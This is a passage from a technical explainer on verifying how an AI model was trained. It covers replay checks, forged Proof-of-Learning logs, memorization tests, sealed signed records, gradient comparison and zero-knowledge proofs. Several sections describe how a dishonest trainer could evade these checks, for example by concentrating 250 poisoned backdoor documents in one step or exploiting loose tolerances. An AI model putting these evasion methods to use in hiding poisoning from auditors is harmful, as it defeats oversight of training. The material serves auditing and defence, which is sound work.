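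- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- any cleaning or other modification, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

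Neither law requires cryptographic evidence, so a developer can comply with both without publishing a hash or a signature. Sharif and Vandendriessche and colleagues both present their systems as helping with the AI Act, and good records do make a summary easier to write. But Sharif's list of relevant articles (12, 13, 15 and 50) omits Article 53, which requires the published summary.

The trainer can still use its signed records to make the summary checkable. Each document's record contains its source address, so a short program can add up the text from each domain and list the top 10%. The trainer then signs the summary together with R1 and the program's hash. The Commission has the power to request documentation from providers. If it asked for the records behind the summary, it could check them against R1, run the program and compare the output with the summary. Answering some of California's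 questions takes more than this, because somebody has to judge whether a document contains personal information and record the answer.

The summary for the existing checkpoint should still describe version 1 after the 300 documents are gone, because the trainer used that corpus. A summary of version 2 would be accurate only for a model trained on version 2.

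## Checking the training run by re-running samples of it

The hypothetical trainer's signed records name a corpus and a checkpoint, but they don't show that the checkpoint was trained on that corpus. The trainer could have also used 250 poisoned documents that it never added to the corpus. It could also claim that it trained the checkpoint on version 2 of the corpus, which leaves out the 300 withdrawn documents, when it used version 1.

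An auditor can check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Re-running a random sample of the training costs much less and can expose cheating that affects a large part of the run, but it will usually miss tampering confined to a single step.

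### The training transcript and the replay check

The verifier needs a training transcript, the trainer's record of the run. It contains the code and settings, the random seeds, the order in which the program read the documents, and intermediate checkpoints with their optimizer state.

Suppose the trainer read the 1,048,576 documents once, in 1,024 steps of 1,024 documents each, and saved a checkpoint at the start and after every 32 steps. This divides the run into 32 segments. A replay check of one segment works like this:

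1. The trainer commits to the transcript, for example by publishing a Merkle root over it.
2. The verifier picks a segment at random, say steps 321 to 352.
3. The trainer sends the checkpoint from step 320 and the 32,768 documents listed for the segment. The verifier checks them against the published roots.
4. The verifier runs the 32 steps with the declared code, settings and seeds.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the trainer's checkpoint from step 352.

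The trainer has to commit before the verifier picks a segment to re-run. Otherwise, the trainer could compute that segment honestly and invent the rest. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends at the released checkpoint.

Storing the checkpoints is a burden. A checkpoint that someone can resume training from includes two 4-byte optimizer values for each weight, so it takes about 700 GB instead of 140 GB, and all 33 checkpoints take 23 TB.

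### Why honest runs differ, and how much difference to allow

Two honest runs of the same segment can end with slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters:

```
python3 -c "print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))"
```

In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives `0.6000000000000001`, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives `0.6`, because rounding depends on how the numbers are grouped. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different GPUs group them differently. The resulting rounding differences carry over into later training steps.

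The verifier therefore has to accept small errors. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

error = distance(replayed end, claimed end) / distance(replayed end, start)

Suppose a model with two weights starts a segment at (0, 0). The trainer claims that it ended at (3, 4), but the replay ends at (3, 4.1). The two endpoints are 0.1 apart and the replay moved the weights a distance of 5.08, so the error is 0.1 / 5.08, or about 2%. If the trainer had skipped the segment and submitted the starting weights as the end, the error would be 100%.

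The tolerance must be larger than the rounding noise but much smaller than the distance between two independent training runs. A verifier can estimate the noise by replaying segments of its own honest run. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they find this way. For their image classifier, whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, this gave tolerances from 5% to 84%. A cheater can exploit a loose tolerance. In one test, the trainer computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed because its 58% error was below the 65% tolerance.

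*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022) argues that nobody can yet choose the best tolerance, because nobody has a precise model of how this noise affects training.

### Proof-of-Learning and the first forgeries

Replay checks for neural networks began as a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, reasoned that someone who steals a model has the final weights but no transcript. They also wanted to let companies check training that they had outsourced. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid log. If g is the training rule, every pair of consecutive weights θ(i) and θ(i+1), with the batch x(i) between them, must satisfy

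distance(θ(i+1), g(θ(i), x(i))) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who worked backwards from the final weights would need at least as much computation as honest training. To save time, their verifier re-ran only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log would contain big jumps.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged valid logs with much less compute than training takes. Their forger picks some starting weights and places false checkpoints close together on a straight line from there to the stolen model. The forger then alters the training data slightly so that training on it barely changes the weights. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the checkpoints are 0.01 apart, a replay from one checkpoint ends about 0.01 from the next and passes.

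Fang and colleagues found that this forgery worked only with lenient settings. The forgers had assumed they could choose a segment length of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, although the verifier should choose both. When Fang and colleagues reduced both tenfold, the attack failed. A more ambitious attack, which uses one synthetic batch to move the weights directly to those of the stolen model, failed for both groups. A small color image has only 3,072 numbers, far too few to control the 270,000 weights of even a small network.

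However, Fang and colleagues then built forgeries that took less computation and worked across different settings. They identified the rule of checking the largest updates as one weakness, because a forger who knows the rule can compute a few large updates honestly and fake all the smaller ones. Choosing segments at random fixes that problem. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how networks learn, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved. Forged transcripts can also support false claims that a trainer has deleted a document's influence.

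### Fixing the seed and the data order in advance

Jia and colleagues only tried to stop forgers who would use less compute than an honest trainer. Choi and colleagues wanted a check that would hold against a trainer willing to use far more, as a company hiding illegal data might be. Such a trainer could search for a harmless dataset, or a convenient set of starting weights, that appears to lead to the same model.

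Their solution is to compute the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(document 1) || H(document 2) || ... || H(document n) || r)

The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the trainer changes one character in a document, it gets a new seed and a different order, so it can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen step. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for the document hashes, and the hypothetical trainer could use R1, the root it has already signed.

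This rule would expose the false claim about the 300 documents. Version 2 has a different root, so a run on it would have used a different order. The checkpoints from the real run fit only the order that R1 produces.

### Testing what the model has just read

A verifier can check the order without re-running any training, because a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this effect by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) on a document d with its average loss on documents that the trainer held out of training:

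M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Here W stands for the weights in one checkpoint. The test looks at how much M rises over the segment in which the trainer claims to have used d:

rise = M(d, W after the segment) − M(d, W before the segment)

Suppose the held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 during the segment, while the loss on d falls from 3.01 to 2.93. M then rises by 0.06, from −0.01 to 0.05. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples documents from the segment and counts how many have a larger rise than the median training document. If the claimed order is false, about half should. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of a count that high by chance is about one in 25,000.

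A related test estimates how many documents the trainer skipped. The verifier picks a threshold so that 10% of held-out documents have a rise below it. If 5% of the segment's documents have a rise below the same threshold, the trainer skipped at most about half of the segment's documents, since skipped documents should behave like held-out ones.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints from three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when updates become smaller.

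The tests caught the known forgeries. When the researchers joined the start of one run to the end of another, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier run's data. Checkpoints placed along a straight line showed no sign of having learned from the claimed data.

These tests take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The verifier samples 1% of the documents and calculates the loss about four times for each, and each calculation takes about a third of the computation of a training step (0.01 × 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%). That figure excludes replays, and in the GPT-2 run, replaying one of the 18 segments would add 5.6%.

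The method's main weakness is in detecting added data, because the verifier can't test whether the model remembers a document the verifier doesn't know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub to one segment, increasing its data by 5%. The memory test didn't detect this, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay confirmed the tampering. A smaller addition might not stand out. Choi and colleagues state that the method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the trainer doesn't know the data in advance and so can't hash it.

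The verifier needs to see the data, weights and code, and a company may refuse. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. A verifier who lacks the compute to replay a long segment could ask the trainer to repeat it, saving checkpoints more often, and then choose a shorter piece to replay.

### A signed record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the work of checking to the trainer. In their system, published in September, a sealed program runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of every update. The program also decides at random which updates to replay, and replays them immediately on the trainer's own GPUs. A shortened record might look like this:

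```
record 352
  hash of record 351
  before step     weight sketch, optimizer hash, batch hash, passage hashes
  after step      weight sketch, optimizer hash
  random draw     0.0042 (below 0.01, so replay this step)
  replay          matches
  public key for record 353
  signature
```

Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it. The random draw that determines whether a step is replayed depends on a hash of the step's result and on a secret inside the program, so the trainer can't know the outcome of the draw until it has committed to the result.

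Hashing all the weights after every step would be too slow, so the program uses a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers computed from the weights. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. In a toy version, a row of four weights (3, 1, 4, 2) is multiplied by a column of halves, which gives a sketch of 5. Changing the 3 to a 5 raises the sketch to 6. To hide that change, a cheater has to change at least one other weight, for example by lowering the 4 to a 2. Liu and Sharma prove that, in general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a change that leaves it the same must affect at least l + 1 weights in the row.

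The sketch also connects the record to the released model. A buyer computes the sketch of the final checkpoint and looks for it in the chain, then checks the signatures and the results of the draws. The buyer needs the starting weights but doesn't have to re-run any training.

To replay a step, the program restores the state before the step and runs the declared training code on the declared batch. It then compares the weight sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with those from the original run. If the trainer secretly added documents to the step, the optimizer state will normally differ and the replay will fail. The program also measures the size of the training code, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

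The proof is much weaker against a trainer who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer state alone. Suppose the sketch keeps 21 numbers for a row of 2,048 weights. The trainer then has to change at least 22 weights to leave the sketch the same. If the trainer changes only 22 weights in a model with 2.02 billion, the single weight that a replay compares would be one of them about once in 92 million replays. Evidence of protection against this attack therefore has to come from experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behavior on chosen text without changing its sketch. The sketch exposed every altered model they reported, and keeping the sketch's error small made it harder to change the chosen outputs without damaging the model's other behavior.

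### Asking whether a passage was used

One can also use the chain to answer questions about particular passages. For each batch, the program uses a rolling hash to hash every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is fixed. This is quick because each value can be computed from the previous one. With L = 2, the tokens 5, 2 and 7 could give the hashes 52 and 27. To get the second, the program subtracts the 50 that came from the first token, multiplies the remaining 2 by 10 and adds 7. The real hash uses much larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

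A publisher can hash a passage from its article in the same way and search the records. A match suggests that the trainer used the passage (an inclusion query), and no match in any record suggests that it didn't (an exclusion query). A search for one of the 300 withdrawn articles should find a match in the existing checkpoint's records, but none in the records of a model retrained on version 2 unless another document contains the same text. Changing one token in every L would defeat the search.

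Using these hashes as evidence has two problems. Anyone who can search for a passage can also test guesses about private documents, as with the unsalted hashes discussed earlier. Rolling hashes aren't designed to resist deliberate collisions, so a trainer could perhaps construct text that matches a passage it never used. The record also contains a secure hash of each batch, which is better evidence if the trainer is willing to reveal the batch.

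### The cost of the record, and the program it depends on

When it replayed 1% of steps, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state and writing the records. The same overhead would add about 1.4 days to the hypothetical 7.4-day training run. Nobody has tested the system on a 70-billion-parameter model.

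The check depends on the sealed program resisting tampering, because the program runs on machines that the trainer controls. It is an obfuscated virtual machine, so its code and keys are scrambled to make them hard to extract. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate it, copy code out of it, or modify it without invalidating the record. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never took place, and replaying more steps wouldn't help detect the forgery.

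Liu and Sharma tested this assumption by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, the software and eight hours to produce a false but valid record. The agent failed, but this is weak evidence because a company or government could spend months on the problem, and they acknowledge that they did not do a full security audit. Parts of the system also share a Python process with the trainer's own code, with only "best-effort" protection. The formal proofs assume a cryptographically secure link instead of the obfuscated program, but such a link would be slower.

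The obfuscated program seems adequate for academic papers and leaderboards, where few people would put that much effort into cheating, but it is a poor basis for trusting a well-funded trainer with a strong reason to lie.

### A statistical judge and a spot-check

Nguyen and colleagues published SciCheck in November for scientists who need to verify one another's training runs. Before training, a scientist posts a blueprint with the dataset, architecture and settings to a ledger that nobody can edit without detection. The verifier then applies two checks.

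In the first, the verifier trains its own model from the blueprint and records statistics about the gradients, the adjustments computed at each step. A statistical judge compares these with the scientist's statistics. One useful statistic is the square of the average gradient divided by the average squared gradient. If a cheater reverses the sign of a share s of the gradients, this ratio falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal level, so reversing 10% cuts it to 64% of normal.

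The second check replays ten random segments of 50 steps. The scientist commits to each epoch (one pass through the data) with a single Merkle root and keeps only the segments the verifier draws, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 2,700 runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The system's F1 score, which combines missed cheats and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976. The system rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the image classifier and none for the other two. It caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted labels. When the scientist skipped the last 10% of training and made up the record, 31% to 47% of runs passed. With 30% skipped, 2% to 4% passed.

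Nearly all the detection of cheating came from replays. The judge couldn't distinguish invented records from genuine ones, because the cheater had copied real statistics and added a little noise. The verifier also had to train a complete model to build the judge, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of retraining. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

The protocol still has gaps. It doesn't check that the segments form one continuous run ending at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and submit the model from another. If the verifier reveals its choices after each epoch, a scientist who has seen all ten choices knows the rest of the run won't be checked and can fake it. Nguyen and colleagues propose fixes for both problems but did not test against forgers who design their logs to pass a replay.

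### Comparing gradients instead of weights

An attacker can try to hide a small push toward some goal inside the tolerance at every step. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and selecting 100 cases where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The attacker added a gradient that favored the wrong answer, making it as large as each check would allow. The attack changed 86 of the 100 answers with no check, and also 86 with the memory test of Choi and colleagues used without replays.

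The weight comparison from Proof-of-Learning blocked all 100 attacks when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but none when it compared them every 2,000 steps, because the tolerance then had to be looser. For an image classifier, 60% of attacks succeeded even with a comparison after every step.

OVIG compares gradients instead. After replaying a segment, the verifier computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the trainer's. It checks the whole range of differences between the two gradients, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights. To set limits on these differences, Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten kinds of GPU and tripled the largest differences they found. None of the attacks succeeded in replayed segments, even those 2,000 steps long. The limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps before tripling, and the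 tripled limits rejected at most 1.1% of segments when reused for a different dataset or setup.

Longer segments also save storage. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With five verifiers each replaying 5% of a million-step run, the total overhead was 14.3%. However, that run changed only 25 million of the model's weights, so the figures are a poor guide to training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. The system also assumes that most of the verifiers are honest.

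| System | Who re-runs the training | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus replays | Small amounts of added data |
| OVIG | A committee of verifiers | 4 billion, most of them frozen | 14.3% of training | Needs an honest majority |
| Training Witnesses | A sealed program on the trainer's machines | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer may break the seal |
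| SciCheck | The verifier | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Untested against skilled forgers |

### How many samples are enough

If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays k segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)^k

This assumes that a replay always recognizes a false segment. If 10% are false, 29 replays give a 95% chance of catching the trainer. If 1% are false, the verifier needs 299:

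```
python3 -c "import math; print(math.ceil(math.log(0.05) / math.log(0.99)))"
```

The number of replays needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so sampling is efficient against a trainer who skips a lot of work or uses a different corpus.

In Training Witnesses, each step has its own small chance of a replay, so the number of false steps matters instead of their share:

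| False steps | Replay 1% of steps | Replay 5% | Replay 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 1% of the training steps are replayed, a run with one false step would pass 99 times in 100, and a run with 250 false steps would pass about one time in 12. Liu and Sharma write that a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to get one that passes, but that is true only if each run has about 458 false steps.

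The tolerance can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose the trainer claims it trained on version 2 and removes the 300 withdrawn documents from its transcript, but keeps the original checkpoints. Each of the 32 segments had about nine of those documents, so almost any segment the verifier picks will be false. But nine documents are only 0.03% of the 32,768 in a segment. A bit-exact replay on identical hardware would expose the difference, but a replay with a tolerance of a few percent probably wouldn't.

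### Poison concentrated in a few steps

The experiments with Training Witnesses spread the tampering evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random sampling. If 1% of steps are replayed, a trainer who secretly adds one poisoned document to each of 250 steps has a 92% chance of being caught. But each step of the hypothetical run reads 1,024 documents, so the trainer could put all 250 poisoned documents into a single step and reduce that chance to 1%.

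It isn't clear that a backdoor planted this way would work. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough, but they scattered the documents at random through the corpus. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a document fades after the segment in which the document appeared, so poison from a single early step might have little effect by the end of training. A trainer could get around this by adding the poison in the last few steps, so the verifier should always replay the final segment as well as the random ones.

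Looking for unusually large weight changes probably wouldn't help much. The 250 documents would increase the data in a 32-step segment by only 0.8%, much less than the 5% that stood out in the GPT-2 experiment.

Dividing the run differently doesn't help either. If only one step is false, the chance of catching it equals the share of training that the verifier re-runs. A 95% chance of catching one false step therefore requires repeating 95% of the training. Nguyen and colleagues report the same limit for their system, which would catch tampering in one segment 1.5% to 12% of the time.

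Su and colleagues try to deter such cheating with a deposit that the trainer loses if a replay fails. They calculate that about $493 is enough for their fine-tuning job at a 5% replay rate. But the required deposit grows with what the cheater stands to gain. If a backdoor in one segment were worth $1 million to the trainer, the deposit would have to be about $21 million under their formula.

Replay checks make it harder to hide poisoned training data. A trainer who includes the 250 documents in the signed corpus will pass every replay, but the documents stay on record, where an auditor can find them once someone discovers the backdoor. To keep them off the record, the trainer has to tamper with the run, which a replay might expose.

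## Proving the training run with zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware

A replay check requires the trainer to hand over documents, intermediate weights and training code, which it may refuse to do, perhaps because its supplier's contract forbids sharing the documents. The trainer could instead give the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that the declared training took place, or train on hardware that signs a report of which program ran. The proof relies on mathematics, but generating it is still far too slow for a 70-billion-parameter model. Using trusted hardware is much faster, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can open the machines.

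### What the verifier receives

To check a zero-knowledge proof of training, the verifier needs only commitments to the corpus, the starting weights and the final weights. The proof establishes that the trainer knows documents and weights that match these commitments, and that the declared training program produces the final weights from the documents and starting weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses much the same definition for models built from decision trees.

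Proving every training step is stronger than replaying a sample of steps. If 250 poisoned documents that aren't in the signed corpus were all used in one step, a replay would probably miss them. A proof of the whole run would fail, because the weights after that step don't follow from the committed documents. But if the 250 documents are in the signed corpus, the proof is valid, and a verifier who can't read the corpus can't detect them.

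### One training step as a set of equations

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 3, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. The batch is a single example with x = 2 and y = 5, and the learning rate is 1/2. The trainer proves the step like this:

1. It commits to the weight and the batch, and proves that the batch lies under R1 at the position that the declared data order gives for this step.
2. It writes the forward pass (the prediction), the backward pass (the gradient) and the update as equations, called constraints.
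3. It proves that the committed values satisfy every constraint, without revealing them.
4. It commits to the new weight, which the next step must start from.

```
forward     p   = w × x       6 = 3 × 2
backward    e   = p - y       1 = 6 - 5
            g   = e × x       2 = 1 × 2
update      2w' = 2w - g      4 = 6 - 2
```

A real training step has trillions of multiplications, so checking them one by one would take too long. Most of them belong to matrix products, whose entries are long sums. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up all its terms. For example, the formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 when x and y are each 0 or 1, and the trainer claims that these numbers add up to 10.

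1. The trainer sends the sum over y as a formula in x, which is 3 + 4x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 23.
3. The trainer sends f(5, y), which is 11 + y. The verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, for which this formula gives 14. The trainer then opens its commitment to f at the point (5, 3), and the result must be 14.

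A trainer who claims a false total has to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a false formula almost never gives the right value at a random point. Real systems choose that point from about 2^254 numbers. Checking a sum of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking a sum of a billion takes 30. The formulas would leak information about the data, so real systems hide them with further commitments.

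Some operations don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the trainer supply the absolute value a and a sign bit s for each input z. The constraints are z = a × (2s − 1) and output = a × s. For z = −4, the trainer supplies a = 4 and s = 0, and the output is 0. The trainer must also prove that a isn't negative, or it could supply a = −4 and s = 1 and get an output of −4.

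For more complicated functions, the two sides agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps these tables small by splitting each input into digits. To look up e^−123, for example, the trainer can multiply e^−100, e^−20 and e^−3, each from its own short table. *zkLoRA* splits each number into five digits, with 65,536 table entries per digit.

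Finally, the trainer combines the steps into one proof. Suppose the constraints of two steps leave remainders d1 and d2, which should both be zero. The verifier picks a random number r, and the trainer proves that d1 + r × d2 = 0. If either remainder isn't zero, at most one value of r would make this true. Cryptographers call this folding, and the trainer repeats it until one claim covers the whole run. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes a verifier under 200 milliseconds to check.

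### Where the proof and the GPU disagree

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where the order of additions never matters. GPUs use floating-point numbers and round intermediate results, so the order can change the answer. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, for instance by storing 0.137 as 137 with an agreed scale of 1,000. The proof covers this whole-number calculation instead of the one the GPU performed. If the trainer has already trained the 140 GB checkpoint in the ordinary way, its weights won't satisfy the proof's constraints exactly. The trainer would have to use the proof's arithmetic from the start, which can lower the model's quality somewhat. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the approximations raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

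The alternative is to write the GPU's rounding rules as constraints. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that one multiplication and addition would then take about 90 constraints. Rounding also breaks the usual shortcuts for matrix products. To check that C = A × B, a verifier can pick a random r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. With matrices and a random vector, this is much faster than computing the product again. But suppose a machine rounds every result to two digits:

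```
A = 1.3    B = 1.7    C = A × B = 2.21, rounded to 2.2    r = 7

A × (B × r) = 1.3 × 12 = 15.6, rounded to 16
C × r       = 2.2 × 7  = 15.4, rounded to 15
```

The check fails even though the trainer was honest. Without a shortcut, the proof has to cover every multiplication. For one matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 50 trillion constraints, or nearly 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs at the speed Peigné and colleagues assume.

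A smaller mismatch is that the signed Merkle tree uses SHA-256, which takes about 7,500 constraints to prove per block of data, compared with about 75 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. A trainer might therefore build a second Merkle tree with Poseidon for the proof. The trainer would then have to show that both trees contain the same documents. Otherwise, it could prove training on one corpus and publish the root of another. Sharma's protocol for matching private records has the same kind of gap.

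### What existing systems prove

Sun and colleagues proved training updates for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second per batch of 64 images. They stack similar operations from different layers and steps and prove them together, so the proof grows only slowly with the length of the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves a model was trained by gradient descent on a committed dataset. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

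Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, works on models with up to 13 billion parameters because it proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving a training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, depending on the model, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. For the slowest model, the total was more than 13 minutes per example.

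*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also covers how training data is selected. The trainer proves that it drew each batch from the committed dataset by the declared rule and kept to agreed quotas. It can prove this without revealing which examples it drew.

| System | What the trainer proves | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Each update of a simple network | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update |
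| Kaizen | A gradient-descent run of any length | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA | A LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters, nearly all frozen | Up to 249 seconds per step, plus up to 554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A whole LoRA fine-tuning run and its choice of data | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | A link between a model and an approved dataset | A fine-tuned language model | Under 1 second per proof |

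The overhead figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The low figure for Verifiable Fine-Tuning is especially hard to interpret without knowing the model's size.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports its own measurements of VeriLoRA. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one training step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 253 seconds with 2,048, between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Verification took 12 to 40 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported about two seconds for the same model. With 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, the proof took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has.

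At the same ratios, proving the hypothetical trainer's 7.4-day run would occupy its cluster for 100 to 225 years. It may take longer, because the trainer updated all 70 billion weights rather than just a few small matrices.

### Proving less than the whole run

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids this overhead by not proving any training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs metadata about an approved dataset. The model's owner commits to the weights and proves a link between those weights, the signed metadata and a particular answer. A doctor can then check that the answer came from a model bound to the hospital's data, without seeing the data or the weights.

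Namazi and colleagues say this gives a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if that holds, it doesn't rule out exposure to other data. The trainer's existing checkpoint was exposed to all 1,048,276 documents of version 2 and to the 300 withdrawn ones, so a true statement about version 2 would still omit the withdrawn documents. Since nobody proves how the weights were produced, the link between weights and dataset seems to depend on the honesty of whoever creates it. ZKPROV suits a hospital that trusts its model supplier and wants to avoid mix-ups, but it is weak evidence if the supplier might lie.

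Tan and colleagues (2025) give a method for proving that the final weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data, however the trainer found them. It works for simple models such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single lowest point. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)², its slope at w is 2 × (w − 3), so a proof that the slope is 0.02 also proves that w is within 0.01 of the optimum. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and a trainer can't steer the result by choosing a random seed. But the loss of a large language model has no single lowest point, and developers usually stop training long before reaching any minimum.

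Liang and colleagues' method lets a trainer prove how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's loss on that text. An auditor could submit the 300 withdrawn documents to see whether the model predicts them suspiciously well. A proof for 512 tokens takes 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, so testing the first 512 tokens of each document would take about 11 hours on one GPU. This is a lower limit, because the researchers timed the main operations separately and left some out. The result would also be weak evidence of where the model's knowledge came from, since it could have learned the same facts from other documents.

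### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné and colleagues want to make zero-knowledge checks affordable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their plan has four stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset's Merkle root and the root of the starting weights. The specification itself stays private.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the roots.
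3. Network taps, devices that the auditor installs on the cables between machines, hash the traffic independently. Otherwise the trainer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place.
4. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of records and then picks steps at random. The trainer repeats the chosen step from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen values match the specification, the published roots and the recorded traffic.

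For each matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10^−20 (0.99^4605). If only one of 33 million entries is wrong, the auditor will almost certainly miss it.

Most of the published figures are estimates. Only the first one in this table comes mainly from measurements:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
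| Slowdown from making GPU results exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes faster hashing code |
| Total overhead for the trainer | 2% to 10% | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 | Estimate |
| All challenges in a 100,000-step run | $326,000 | Estimate |
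| Time to a deployable prototype | About 36 months | Estimate |

The total is far below what an earlier estimate implies, but the two cover different amounts of checking. According to Peigné and colleagues, *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000-fold. At that rate, the cluster would need about 10,000 years to prove the hypothetical 7.4-day run. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a full check of one step takes about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, which sampling reduces roughly 200,000-fold. They then prove only a few of the steps. Proving all 100,000, even with sampling inside each one, would cost $1.4 billion, compared with a training budget of $100 million.

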